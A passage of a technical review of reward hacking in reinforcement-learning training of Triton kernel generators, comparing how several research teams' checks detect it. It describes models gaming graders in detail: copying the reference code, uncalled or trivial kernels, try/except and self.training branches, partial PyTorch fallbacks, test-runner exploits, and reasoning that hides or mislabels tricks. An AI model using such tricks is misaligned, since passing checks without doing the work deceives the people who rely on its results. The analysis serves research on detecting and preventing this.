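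The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of two models. On TritonBench-T, a separate set of Triton tasks, KernelLLM had at least one valid answer on 87% of tasks and AutoTriton on 68%. On KernelBench Level 1, the figures were 42% for KernelLLM and 97% for AutoTriton.

### What each check rejects

Woo and colleagues' check has two parts. A linter (a program that applies fixed rules to source code) looks for a Triton kernel, confirms that the code calls it, and flags reliance on PyTorch modules. A large language model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, then reads the code and decides whether it is "cheating" under five rules:

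- All core computation must be in Triton, with no part of it handed to PyTorch's high-level functions.
- The kernel must do more than copy its input or add zero to it.
- It must not leave out a necessary step.
- It must address a known performance bottleneck.
- It must make efficient use of the GPU's parallelism.

The last two rules are about quality. A kernel written in good faith by a beginner would break the last rule if it did all the work in one thread, and under the prompt the judge would have to call it cheating. "Invalid" is therefore broader than "hacked".

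It is also slightly unclear which tests Woo and colleagues turned off for the score without the check. They label that score as lacking their "robust verifier", which by their definition includes the test for a Triton kernel, but in their explanation they say that only the functionality checks are missing. If the test for a kernel was off as well, AutoTriton's answers to some of its 30 lost tasks could be plain PyTorch code with no kernel.

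Liu and colleagues' launch check tests only whether a Triton kernel runs, not what it computes. An illustration that Woo and colleagues drew up for their own check, shortened here, shows what this misses:

```python
def forward(self, x, y):
    z = x @ y                  # PyTorch multiplies the matrices
    return triton_copy(z)      # a kernel runs, but only copies
```

A kernel executes, so this code would pass Liu and colleagues' check. It fails Woo and colleagues' check because PyTorch does the multiplication.

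A launch check should almost never reject honest work, because a genuine Triton kernel has to run to produce its output. The 10% is best read as the rate of the most blatant hacks, in which no custom kernel does anything, and is probably too low for any broader definition.

### How partial fallbacks change the Level 2 rate

The three teams disagree most about partial fallbacks. Baronio and colleagues call them hacks, Woo and colleagues reject them as invalid, and Liu and colleagues accept them as correct but lazy.

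The disagreement matters more on Level 2, where a model can easily write a kernel for one operation and leave the others unchanged, than on Level 1, where there is little to split.

AutoTriton's Level 2 results show the effect. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, 30.6% of its answers were correct, ran at least one Triton kernel and were at least as fast as PyTorch. In Woo and colleagues' evaluation, it gave a valid and correct answer in ten attempts on only 1% of tasks, and no valid answer was as fast as PyTorch.

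The number of attempts can't explain the gap, since ten attempts should give a higher score than one. The teams also used different GPUs, but that affects speed much more than correctness. Differences in prompts and in the number of turns may account for some of the gap. Most of it probably comes from code that runs a kernel but leaves part of the computation to PyTorch. There is a similar gap on Level 3, where Liu and colleagues credit AutoTriton with 7.5% and Woo and colleagues find no correct answers.

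Combining the two audits gives a rough estimate of how much the definition of a hack matters. If 30.6% of answers succeeded under the launch check, at least 31 of the 100 Level 2 tasks had a successful answer. Without any check, AutoTriton solved 94. If a hack means no kernel runs, then at most about 63 of those 94 apparent successes depended on hacks, and the real number could be much lower. If partial fallbacks also count, the number is 93.

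It is hard to call all 93 cheating, because Woo and colleagues' evaluation prompt told every model that it had "complete freedom to choose the set of operators" to replace and could leave others unchanged. An answer could follow those instructions exactly and still fail the judge's stricter rule.

The 1% is a fair measure of how often AutoTriton could write a whole Level 2 task in Triton, but it is much too high as an estimate of how often the model cheated.

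### Measuring the kernel's share of the work

Liu and colleagues also have a way to grade partial fallbacks instead of accepting or rejecting them all. They measure the time spent in the model's own kernels as a share of total GPU time:

$$\text{profiling ratio} = \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

The kernel that only sums over channels has a share of 0.014%, so even an infinitely fast version would make no noticeable difference. The kernels in Liu and colleagues' example of good fusion have a share of 86.15%.

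For the final models, the training program adds this ratio to the reward for correct code and uses it to choose which answers the model learns from. It discards answers with a ratio below 0.3 and keeps those above 0.4. Between these values, the chance of keeping an answer rises steadily from 0 to 1.

The table below applies the published rules to several kinds of code. No team ran all three tests on the same examples.

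| Code | Launch check | Profiling filter | Woo and colleagues' check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that never runs | Rejected | Discarded | Rejected |
| Kernel that copies PyTorch's result | Accepted | Depends on the time the copy takes | Rejected |
| Channel-sum kernel with 0.014% of GPU time | Accepted | Discarded | Rejected |
| Kernels with 86.15% of GPU time, convolution left to PyTorch | Accepted | Kept | Rejected |
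| Efficient kernels for every operation | Accepted | Kept | Accepted |

The 86.15% example matters most for the dispute. Liu and colleagues present it as a success, but it is cheating under Woo and colleagues' rules, which explicitly forbid using PyTorch for convolution.

The profiling ratio is a better guide to partial fallbacks than a simple yes or no, but because it measures time, a slow kernel scores higher than a fast one that does the same work. Suppose a task has a convolution that takes PyTorch 9 milliseconds and some lighter steps that take 1 millisecond. If a good kernel does the lighter steps in 0.5 milliseconds, the code is slightly faster than PyTorch, but the kernel's share of the runtime is 5%, so the filter discards it. If a bad kernel takes 5 milliseconds for the same steps, the code runs at 0.71x PyTorch's speed, but the kernel's share is 36%, and the filter keeps it more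 than half the time.

Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term in the reward stops a model from gaining by writing slow kernels. In this example it barely does, since the reward is 2.11 for the good kernel and 2.07 for the bad one. A low ratio can mean that the model avoided the hard part, or that the hard part was already as fast as possible.

### How often the model judge is wrong

Liu and colleagues criticize TritonRL for relying on an "imprecise" model judge, but they give no error rate for the judge. Woo and colleagues didn't give one either in their February 2026 preprint of TritonRL, but the version they published later that year at COLM, a conference on language models, adds two tests of the judge.

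In the larger test, they took 4,000 kernels that AutoTriton, KernelLLM and versions of TritonRL had written for Level 1 tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.5, which played no part in the training, judge them with the same instructions. Using its verdicts as the reference, they report that the linter and judge together had false positive and false negative rates of 2% each.

This is good evidence that the verdicts don't depend on the quirks of one model. It can't show that the rules are right, because both models followed the same ones. If the rules treat an honest partial fallback as cheating, two models that apply them carefully will both give the wrong verdict.

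The other test compared the judge with human experts on 22 kernels that had passed the correctness tests. Opus 4.5 considered about half of them valid. The false positive rate was 5% and the false negative rate was 9%.

Those percentages match one and two kernels out of 22. If Woo and colleagues calculated them that way, the error rates within each group are about twice as high, since each group had only about 11 kernels. Woo and colleagues also don't say whether a "positive" is a valid kernel or a cheating one, so the judge may have wrongly rejected either one honest kernel or two. Two out of 11 would be 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 52%. The sample is too small to show much more than that the judge is usually right.

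Even an 18% error rate would not explain AutoTriton's drop on Level 1 if the errors were random. A task with two honest, correct answers would lose credit only if the judge wrongly rejected both, which would happen about 3% of the time. Even if all 87 apparent successes were honest and each had only one correct answer, the judge would remove about 16 tasks, but it removed 30.

The opposite mistake, accepting a hack as an honest solution, becomes more likely over ten answers. If the judge accepted 5% of hacks, a task with ten successful hacks would have a 40% chance of counting as honestly solved. Random errors could therefore easily make AutoTriton's 57% too high.

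Systematic errors would be more serious. For example, the judge might reject every kernel for a simple activation function because the task has no real bottleneck. The Level 1 results are evidence against this, since TritonRL produced at least one valid answer on every task. Woo and colleagues also repeated the Level 1 evaluation with Opus 4.5 as the judge, and AutoTriton scored 54%, close to the original 57%.

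All of these tests used Level 1 tasks. There is no published error rate for the judge on Level 2, where it had to determine how much PyTorch use was acceptable and where its verdicts lowered AutoTriton's result from 94% to 1%.

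## Separating what training taught from what the model already did

When a finished model hacks its reward, it may have learned to do so from reinforcement learning or from worked examples, or the base model may already have done it. To find out which, researchers need to count hacks before and after each stage, using the same check each time. The published papers contain a few such comparisons, which point to different causes for different hacks.

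The explanations also overlap, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces. Any hack that training made common must have appeared at least once while it was still rare. The practical question is how common each hack was before training and how much training changed that.

### Shortcuts without any kernel training

Woo and colleagues also tested general models with no special training in kernels. The table gives the share of KernelBench tasks each model solved in ten attempts, first without the team's check for genuine Triton code and then with it.

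| Model | Level 1, without → with | Level 2, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25% → 23% | 56% → 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35% → 35% | 77% → 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% → 62% | 68% → 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87% → 81% | 81% → 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (685B) | 74% → 69% | 79% → 14% |

On Level 2, the check removed nearly all of the Qwen3 models' apparent successes. These models seem to hand part of a fusion task to PyTorch by default when the prompt permits it. A kernel reward can't have taught them to do this, since they never received one. They also weren't evading an instruction, because the evaluation prompt allowed them to leave operators unchanged.

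The Level 1 results show that the habit has limits. Each task is a single operation, so a model can hand over little except the whole task, and no model in the table lost more than 6 points. A model could still have copied many answers without losing more, because a copied answer does not affect the score on a task that the model also solved honestly. But a copy of the reference always gives the right output, so a model that often copied would solve most tasks when the check is off. Qwen3-8B solved only 25% in ten attempts, so few of its invalid answers can have been working copies of PyTorch code.

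Untrained models of the same size already clearly produced the partial fallbacks seen after training, but not the wholesale copying seen on Level 1. AutoTriton's apparent Level 1 score of 87%, which fell by 30 points under the same check, looks quite different from Qwen3-8B's.

A model with no kernel training may still have had reinforcement learning on other tasks. DeepSeek-R1 got much of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning on automatically scored math and programming problems. Its tendency to leave work to PyTorch could come from that earlier training, but none of the kernel papers tests for this.

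### What the worked examples teach

KernelLLM is the best case for studying imitation alone, because its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on KernelBook without using a reward at any stage. Woo and colleagues found at least one valid answer among ten on only 42% of Level 1 tasks and 3% of Level 2 tasks. The model wrote code that compiled on 99% of Level 1 tasks when the check was off, but on most tasks all ten of its answers failed the check.

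Woo and colleagues report that, before this fine-tuning, Llama had a lower rate of functional violations, where the code contains a Triton kernel but does not use it to do the required work. Imitation training therefore raised the rate even though there was no reward to exploit.

The training data is a likely reason, since the compiler-generated code in KernelBook can also call PyTorch for a convolution. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general weakness of training on compiler output, which often relies on the compiler's internal libraries. A model trained on it may come to rely on them too. They give this as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning but do not measure the effect.

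KernelLLM's results fit the argument. If the model had learned to use a library call for every convolution, it would fail the check on all ten attempts at a convolution task and pass on tasks where the compiler generates real Triton. That would explain why its failures cluster so heavily by task, but nobody has published a breakdown by operation that would confirm it.

AutoTriton may have learned the same thing before its reinforcement learning began. Li and colleagues produced part of its fine-tuning data by running PyTorch code through the compiler. A language model then renamed variables, added comments and removed clutter, and tests confirmed that the output still matched. They describe no step that checks where the computation takes place, so an example that handled the bias in Triton but left the convolution to PyTorch would have passed.

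The two versions of TritonRL, one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers and the other on GPT-OSS 120B's, show how much the choice of examples can matter. Woo and colleagues tested each before and after reinforcement learning:

| Worked examples from | Stage | Level 2, without → with the check | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning only | 67% → 13% | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | After reinforcement learning | 77% → 23% | 54 |
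| GPT-OSS 120B | Fine-tuning only | 25% → 13% | 12 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | After reinforcement learning | 30% → 23% | 7 |

After fine-tuning, both versions solved 13% of tasks with valid code. But the version that learned from DeepSeek-R1 appeared to solve another 54% with code that the check rejected, compared with 12% for the other version. Reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks solved with valid code by 10 percentage points for each version and barely changed the gap in rejected code.

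The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the GPT-OSS version also had three passes over its examples instead of two and a higher limit on answer length. GPT-OSS is also a surprising source of this restraint, since its own Level 2 results fell from 81% to 15%. The prompts may partly explain this, because the one for the worked examples was stricter about replacing operators than the evaluation prompt. But DeepSeek-R1 had the same two prompts, and its student kept the habit.

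### AutoTriton at four stages

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning encourages hacking comes from AutoTriton. Li and colleagues counted the answers that lacked the label `@triton.jit` at four stages or variants of training:

| Version | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench Level 1 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66 | 10 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 4 |
| After reinforcement learning on test results alone | 18 | 25 |
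| After reinforcement learning with the label rule (final model) | 5 | 6 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the missing kernels. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct output then brought them back, and on Level 1 it raised their number well above the base model's. In the version with the label rule, the number stayed close to its level after fine-tuning.

The only intended difference between the last two versions is the rule, so comparing them gives some evidence about cause. If each task had one answer, random sampling is unlikely to explain the rise from 4 answers in 100 to 25 (p < 0.001 on a standard test of the difference) or the rise from 4 to 18 on TritonBench-T (p of about 0.002). Differences such as 4 versus 6 could easily be chance. These tests account only for random variation in the answers. Each version comes from a single training run, and another run with the same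 settings could have produced different results.

The table counts missing kernels, which are not always hacks. The base model had 66, but it gave the right output on only about 6 of the 166 TritonBench-T tasks, so at least 60 of the 66 were plain failures unless that score already excluded code without a kernel. The increase under test-only rewards is more suspicious, but Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 18 and 25 had the right output.

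The count stopped at 25, although plain PyTorch could have earned full reward on every task. Under this reward, a PyTorch copy scores the same as a correct Triton kernel, so training favors the copy only when the model's kernels fail. The run was also short, at about 98 steps.

### One hack in place of another

AutoTriton's uncalled kernels are counted as ordinary Triton code, so the last row of the table is not clear evidence that the label rule succeeded.

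The problem was worse in the run that skipped supervised fine-tuning, where uncalled kernels made up most of the hacking. The reward still rose steadily, which would look like progress on a chart. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps prevent hacking as well as teaching syntax. A model that can write some working kernels can earn reward without hacking. But the fine-tuned model also ended up producing uncalled kernels, so fine-tuning reduced the problem without removing it.

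Proving substitution in the strict sense would require counts of both hacks before and after the rule came in, and no such counts exist for uncalled kernels. The evidence does show that the label rule held down the hack it could detect, and that a hack it could not detect was common in the same project.

An independent comparison supports this. Woo and colleagues put AutoTriton and its base model, Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, through their own check, and also trained Seed-Coder with their own method:

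| Model | Level 1: tasks with a valid answer | Level 2: tasks with a valid answer | Level 2: tasks solved with valid code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder, no kernel training | 91% | 49% | 1% |
| AutoTriton | 97% | 11% | 1% |
| Seed-Coder with TritonRL's training | 99% | 86% | 17% |

On Level 2, the base model often tried to write the whole task in Triton, but it produced valid code that compiled on only 12% of tasks. AutoTriton rarely tried this. Its valid answers nearly always compiled, but it produced far fewer of them and solved no more tasks honestly than the base model. This outcome wasn't inevitable for Seed-Coder, which became much more honest when trained with different examples and a stricter check.

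This comparison covers all of AutoTriton's training, so it can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of reinforcement learning. A rough calculation suggests that reinforcement learning contributed a lot. In Li and colleagues' tests on Level 2, 27% of answers had the right output after fine-tuning and 45% after reinforcement learning. When Woo and colleagues later tested the final model on Level 2, only 1% of its single answers were valid. If that also held in the earlier tests, at least 44% of the final model's answers had the right output but were invalid. At most 27% of the fine-tuned model's answers could have been like this, so reinforcement learning would have added at least 17 percentage points. The true increase could be smaller because the two teams used different prompts, and Li and colleagues' prompt asked more firmly for a Triton version.

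Dr. Kernel's training followed a similar pattern on Level 2, the next level of difficulty. With the launch check ruling out kernels that were never called, the share of answers at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues explain that the model had settled on replacing trivial operations, which is enough to pass the check and match PyTorch's speed.

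They added the profiling terms to the reward for this reason, and those terms substantially raised the number of faster kernels. But much of the final gain came from answers that barely beat PyTorch. The share of answers at least as fast as PyTorch rose from 8.8% for the fine-tuned 8B model to 46.0% for the finished one, a gain of about 37 points. About 23 of those points came from answers with speedups between 1.0x and 1.2x. Some of these are surely genuine kernels for tasks with little room for improvement, so the 23 points are only an upper bound on how much partial fallback remained.

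### How one copy can dominate a group

The arithmetic of GRPO explains how a rare habit can spread quickly. In symbols, the group-normalized advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation.

Suppose that 15 of 16 kernels fail and the other is a copy of the reference, which scores 1.3 under Kevin's formula if no check catches it. The mean is 1.3/16, so the copy is 15/16 of its own reward above the mean. The standard deviation is $1.3 \times \sqrt{15}/16$. The reward appears in both and cancels:

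$$A_{\text{copy}} = \frac{1.3 \times 15/16}{1.3 \times \sqrt{15}/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$$

A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, whatever its reward, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. Some software divides by the sample standard deviation, which lowers the success's advantage to 3.75.

If one of those failures were instead a genuine kernel at half of PyTorch's speed, which scores 0.8, the copy's advantage would drop to 3.26 and the genuine kernel's would be 1.87. Training would then encourage both, but the copy about 1.7 times as strongly.

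The table gives these cases and a few others, with and without the division by the standard deviation:

| Group of 16 | Answer | Score | Advantage, divided | Advantage, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, 15 failures | Copy | 1.3 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| 1 genuine kernel at 0.1x, 15 failures | Genuine kernel | 0.4 | 3.87 | 0.38 |
| 1 copy, 1 genuine kernel at 0.5x, 14 failures | Copy | 1.3 | 3.26 | 1.17 |
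| | Genuine kernel | 0.8 | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| 8 genuine kernels at 0.5x, 8 failures | Each genuine kernel | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10 copies, 1 genuine kernel at 0.5x, 5 failures | Each copy | 1.3 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| | Genuine kernel | 0.8 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Baronio and colleagues write that hacked kernels were probably the only ones with a positive reward in their early runs and so "get disproportionately reinforced due to advantage normalization". Being the only rewarded kernels explains most of this effect. Normalization divides by the standard deviation, which favours any rare success, honest or not. With the division, a lone copy gets exactly the same reinforcement as a lone genuine kernel that runs at a tenth of PyTorch's speed. Without it, the copy would get more than three times as much. The division does favour the copy over honest work on easier tasks. A lone copy on a hard task gets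 nearly four times the reinforcement of each honest kernel in a group where half succeed, compared with about three times without the division.

In the last and most damaging case in the table, 10 of the 16 answers are copies, which raises the group's mean reward above 0.8 and gives the half-speed kernel a negative advantage. Training then makes this honest answer less likely, even though its output was correct and its reward was positive.

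Copying can also speed up before it gets that far. If a group of 16 has $k$ copies and the rest fail, each copy's advantage is $\sqrt{(16-k)/k}$, and the copies' advantages add up to $\sqrt{k(16-k)}$. Each copy's advantage shrinks as copying spreads, but the sum grows from 3.87 for one copy to 8 for eight. The total push towards copying therefore increases until half the group copies.

Kevin's final run used larger groups, normalizing rewards over all 64 kernels from a task's 16 four-turn trajectories. If the only success among them were a copy on the first turn of one trajectory, its advantage would be $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.94. By then, copies that the checks could recognize earned no reward, so this would apply only to an undetected hack.

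These numbers give the direction and relative strength of each push. The model actually changes less, and less regularly, because GRPO limits how far one update can shift the probability of each piece of text.

TritonRL and Dr. Kernel don't divide by the standard deviation. TritonRL only subtracts the group's mean, as in the table's last column. Dr. Kernel compares each answer with the mean of the others in its group, which in a group of 16 makes every advantage 16/15 as large as in that column. It recommends this for hard tasks because a rare success gets its full weight. A rare hack that the check missed would also get its full weight, although the difference is less than 7%.

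None of these variants solves the basic problem, since a lone copy gets a positive advantage in all of them. A check solves it for the copies it catches by scoring them zero, but a zero penalizes a copy only if another answer in the group scores higher.

This may be why TritonRL's shortcuts were so persistent on fusion tasks. Its check denied reward to partial fallbacks, and Woo and colleagues report that full solutions were too rare to provide much signal. After fine-tuning, the model produced a valid answer on 55% of Level 2 tasks. Reinforcement learning on single operations alone raised this to 63%, but it was 50% after reinforcement learning on fusion tasks alone. The drop from 55% to 50% could be chance, but there is no sign that training on fusion tasks with the check reduced the shortcuts.

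### Dr. Kernel with and without its check

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the launch check by training the fine-tuned 8B model with reinforcement learning twice, once with the check and once without it, keeping all other settings the same. They evaluated both models with the check on and counted hacks as failures.

The share of Level 2 answers that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising when training included the check, but plateaued after about 50 steps without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that training needs the check to be effective.

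A plateau alone would be weak evidence of hacking, because reward can level off for other reasons. Baronio and colleagues saw their single-turn reward level off after about 50 steps, and they attributed this to the model's lack of chances to fix nearly correct kernels. In another Dr. Kernel variant, which used GRPO's ordinary baseline, reward levelled off after about 200 steps with the check on. When Tehrani and colleagues trained 4B, 8B and 32B Qwen models with reinforcement learning, the reward quickly stopped rising, which they took as a sign that the models could solve only a limited number of problems.

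The Dr. Kernel result is stronger because the two runs differed only in whether they used the check. The natural explanation is that hacks earned reward that would otherwise have gone to better kernels. But there is no published hacking rate for the run without the check, and no repeat of either run, so the size of the effect is unknown.

For the 14B model, by contrast, Liu and colleagues report the hacking rate throughout training, but only with the check on. On Level 2, the rate fell from about 20% at the start to about 3%.

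A fifth of cases were hacks before reinforcement learning had any effect, so the hacking must have come from the Qwen base model or from the fine-tuning on GPT-5's examples. Liu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5's answers failed the launch check, or whether they removed such answers from the examples.

The fall in the rate of uncalled kernels shows that training can suppress a habit when it earns no reward and honest alternatives are available. The launch check may not be the only cause, because the finished 14B model was also trained with the profiling terms, which discourage uncalled kernels too. And since the launch check accepts trivial kernels, switching from an uncalled kernel to a trivial one would have lowered the rate as much as writing a complete kernel.

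There is no 14B run without the check, so nobody knows whether the rate would have stayed at 20% or risen.

### What "within short runs" can mean

None of the four main papers gives the step at which a hack first appeared. The runs were short, but they show only that the hack was there by the end, not that the model discovered it within a few dozen steps.

AutoTriton gives the clearest before-and-after count. Missing kernels on Level 1 rose from 4 to 25 during training, which lasted about 98 steps if the test-only version trained for as long as the final one. The increase could have come at any point in that run. For Dr. Kernel without its check, the damage was visible by about step 50. The Kevin paper gives no run length for its 7B trials. Its published runs lasted 50 steps (single-turn) and 40 steps (multi-turn), but Baronio and colleagues don't link the partial fallbacks they saw to either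 run.

Steps are also a poor measure of how many chances a model had to produce a hack by accident. If Dr. Kernel's batch size counts tasks, its first 50 steps produced about 38,000 kernels, nearly twice as many as Kevin's whole final run. A hack that appeared once in 10,000 kernels would have occurred about twice in Kevin's run and about four times in those 50 steps.

For a common habit, discovery takes no time. If 20% of answers are hacks at the start and the answers are independent, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one is

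$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97$$

so nearly every group gives training something to reinforce from the first step. At AutoTriton's 4% after fine-tuning, the chance is about 48%. Even at 0.1%, which would be hard to notice in a benchmark of 100 tasks, about one group in 63 would contain a hack.

The hacks with published starting rates were already present at step 0, so the useful figure is the step at which their rates begin to rise in a run without a check on hacking, not the step at which they first appear. Finding it would require regular hack counts from such a run. The only published curve, for Dr. Kernel's 14B model, comes from a run with a check.

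## Judging how much ability each hack needs

A model can copy the reference implementation using only the text of its prompt, but fooling a timer seems to require some understanding of how it works. If mid-sized models can manage only hacks like copying, the evidence from kernel training covers only the simplest kind of reward hacking.

### What a model has to know

The table orders the main hacks by how much a model would have to know to write them on purpose.

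| Hack | Knowledge needed | Where a model could get it | Reported in kernel training at 7B to 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the reference | None beyond the prompt | The prompt contains the code | Yes, at 7B and 8B |
| Try/except with PyTorch as the fallback | How Python programs handle errors | Ordinary Python code | Yes, at 7B |
| Uncalled kernel | That an answer without a kernel earns nothing | The prompt and the worked examples, which call for a kernel | Yes, at 8B |
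| Branch on `self.training` | Which mode the evaluation leaves the module in | PyTorch's default setting | One example, at 8B |
| Timing hack, such as returning a saved answer | When the timer runs, and on which inputs | The test software, which the model does not see | No |

Partial fallbacks don't fit this order, because they take some skill at writing small kernels and no knowledge of the evaluation.

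A model can also write most of these hacks without the knowledge in the table. If it has learned to begin every answer with a Triton kernel and then writes the `forward` method in familiar PyTorch, the kernel goes uncalled, whether or not the model has learned about a format rule. Similarly, it may branch on `self.training` because this is common in PyTorch code, where some layers need it.

The inheritance hack from the early Kevin runs depended on a detail of the test software. Code that begins `class ModelNew(Model)` crashes unless `Model` is already defined when it runs. The prompt Baronio and colleagues publish shows the reference class but includes no information about whether the evaluation loads it together with the answer. Evidently it did, and the 7B model could have learned this only by trying.

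Timing hacks may be harder to find by chance. Saving a result for reuse is an ordinary optimization, and it could earn a high reward in TritonRL's set-up, where Woo and colleagues average the running time over ten runs on one input. Code that stored its last input and output would do the work once and skip it nine times. But it would have to check whether the input had changed, because returning the first answer every time would fail the correctness test, which uses five different inputs.

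Two experiments outside kernel writing suggest that something other than size keeps mid-sized models from hacks like these. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one with the numbers and the target and the other with the test. The models could rewrite both files. After reinforcement learning with no examples of cheating, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of its answers, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

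That hack alters the problem, and the model that used it has less than half the parameters of the smallest model used for Kevin. The hack was easy because the puzzle's target was in a file that the model was supposed to edit. In kernel training, the model submits a class and the test software supplies the inputs, so changing the size of the inputs is much harder.

The other experiment, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), gave models the missing knowledge directly. It used four open models of 7B to 14B parameters and three ways to fool a program that runs software tests: the code can end the program early with a signal for success, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a settings file that causes failed tests to be reported as passed. In some runs, the prompt described these tricks. In others,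 the models had earlier been trained on documents about the testing software.

After 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, all four models used such tricks, although the 7B model that had learned from documents started later and used them less often. Models of this size can therefore exploit a grader once they know how it works. Since the researchers supplied that knowledge, the experiment doesn't show that the models would have worked it out on their own.

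### How sampling can replace insight

A model in training doesn't have to work anything out if it produces enough answers. Each step of Kevin's final run produced 8 × 16 × 4 = 512 kernels. If each kernel contains a certain hack with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ kernels contains it is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

By this calculation, a hack with a probability of 0.1% has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once within one step and a 99.4% chance within ten. The table extends the calculation to rarer hacks and to two full training runs. The last column assumes that Dr. Kernel's batch size is the number of tasks.

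| Probability per kernel | One Kevin step (512 kernels) | Ten Kevin steps (5,120) | Kevin's whole run (20,480) | Dr. Kernel's whole run (230,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.4% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 19% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% | 21% |

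These figures apply to the final 32B run. Baronio and colleagues don't give the batch size of the early runs in which the 7B model hacked.

The formula assumes that the kernels are independent and that the probability stays constant, but neither assumption is quite true. The four turns of a trajectory share a history, and a model that has hacked once may do so again. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, where three frontier models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the answer hidden in a file. A model that had read the file in one game almost always read it again in a later one.

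Hacks also cluster by task, which makes discovery slower. Suppose the average is still 0.1%, but the hack occurs on only one task in 50, where 5% of kernels contain it. The chance of seeing it within one Kevin step falls from 40% to about 14%, and within ten steps from 99.4% to about 79%. During training, the probability of a hack rises once it has received a higher reward than the other answers in its group. Before that, the probability can drift up or down.

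The calculation covers only a hack's first appearance. A hack that appears once may fail the correctness test, or the update that follows may be too small to matter.

Sampling finds hacks most easily when they need only one unusual choice. If a hack needs three at once, each with an independent 1% probability, its overall probability is one in a million, and Kevin's whole run would have had a 2% chance of producing it at all. But if each choice is rewarded on its own, training can make the first one common before the next one appears, and each takes only a training step or so to appear.

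The published example with the branch on `self.training` could have developed in two steps. The model first leaves the kernel uncalled, which still earns the correctness reward if nothing checks whether the kernel runs. It then skips the computation as well, which increases the measured speedup. The second step is rewarded only if training rewards speed, as it did for Dr. Kernel. AutoTriton's reward did not include speed, so if AutoTriton wrote the example, the branch is more likely a habit from other PyTorch code than a result of the reward.

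A partial version of the saved-answer hack earns no reward, because code that stores its output but never returns it gains nothing, and code that returns it for the wrong input fails. This and the weak checks for the hack may be among the reasons nobody has reported it in models of this size.

Models can learn to exploit a reward with little insight, as an experiment with chat models shows. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a fake reward that favored the word "absolutely", tracked by how often the word appeared in the answers. Nobody could deduce from a chat request that this word would be rewarded. Models that reasoned before answering exploited the reward sooner, but those that answered directly also ended up near the maximum.

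### Whether a hack shows intent

GRPO reinforces answers according to their reward, regardless of why the model produced them, so a model that first leaves a kernel uncalled by accident can end up doing it most of the time. This can happen without the model having a representation of the grader or a goal of deceiving anyone.

The fact that a hack is common in a trained model is poor evidence of intent. Better evidence would be the model mentioning the grader in its reasoning before the hack appears, or changing its behavior when the prompt describes a different grader. Neither Baronio and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report testing the effect of describing a different grader.

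Baronio and colleagues also published their hacks as code, without the reasoning that produced it. The bits of reasoning they do quote concern a different problem. QwQ-32B had always begun its reasoning with "Okay,", but after 40 steps of training it began to use odd variants such as "Okay Holy crap". The group tracked these openings as an early sign that training was about to break down.

The model's summaries of its own changes are probably a better source. Kevin's prompt asks for one after each answer, and the training program passes them on to later turns. A summary that described a PyTorch copy as a new CUDA kernel would at least show that the model gave a false account of its code. The paper prints no summaries from hacked answers.

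The 7B model's try/except example prints a failure message, so it was probably not written to fool a reader.

Hu and colleagues examined the reasoning of the models that had learned about the tricks from documents. They had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the reasoning behind confirmed hacks by whether it acknowledged the trick, left it out, or presented it as legitimate. For the two Qwen models, about 30% of this reasoning left the trick out or presented it as legitimate. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, nearly 100% did, mostly by leaving the trick out.

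When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a trick it uses, the omission is hard to interpret. It could be concealment, but a habit reinforced by training may also need no reasoning. Cases where a model does mention the trick are more informative, because they show that some models of this size can describe a trick while using it. In runs where the prompt included the tricks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could still identify them as reward hacks when asked, yet it described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

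None of this transfers directly to the kernel models, which nobody had taught about their graders.

### Too little ability, or too much?

Baronio and colleagues say that reward hacking typically appears when a model isn't capable enough for its task, because its hacked answers are then probably the only ones that get any reward. They moved to QwQ-32B partly because their 7B model failed.

AutoTriton's heavier hacking in the run without worked examples fits this explanation.

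The move from 7B to 32B is much weaker evidence, because it wasn't a controlled comparison. Several other things changed during the project:

- **The checks.** Baronio and colleagues added rules against the 7B model's hacks, and later a stricter one against PyTorch's functional operators.
- **The tasks.** They enlarged some tensors and fixed the recycled-output bug.
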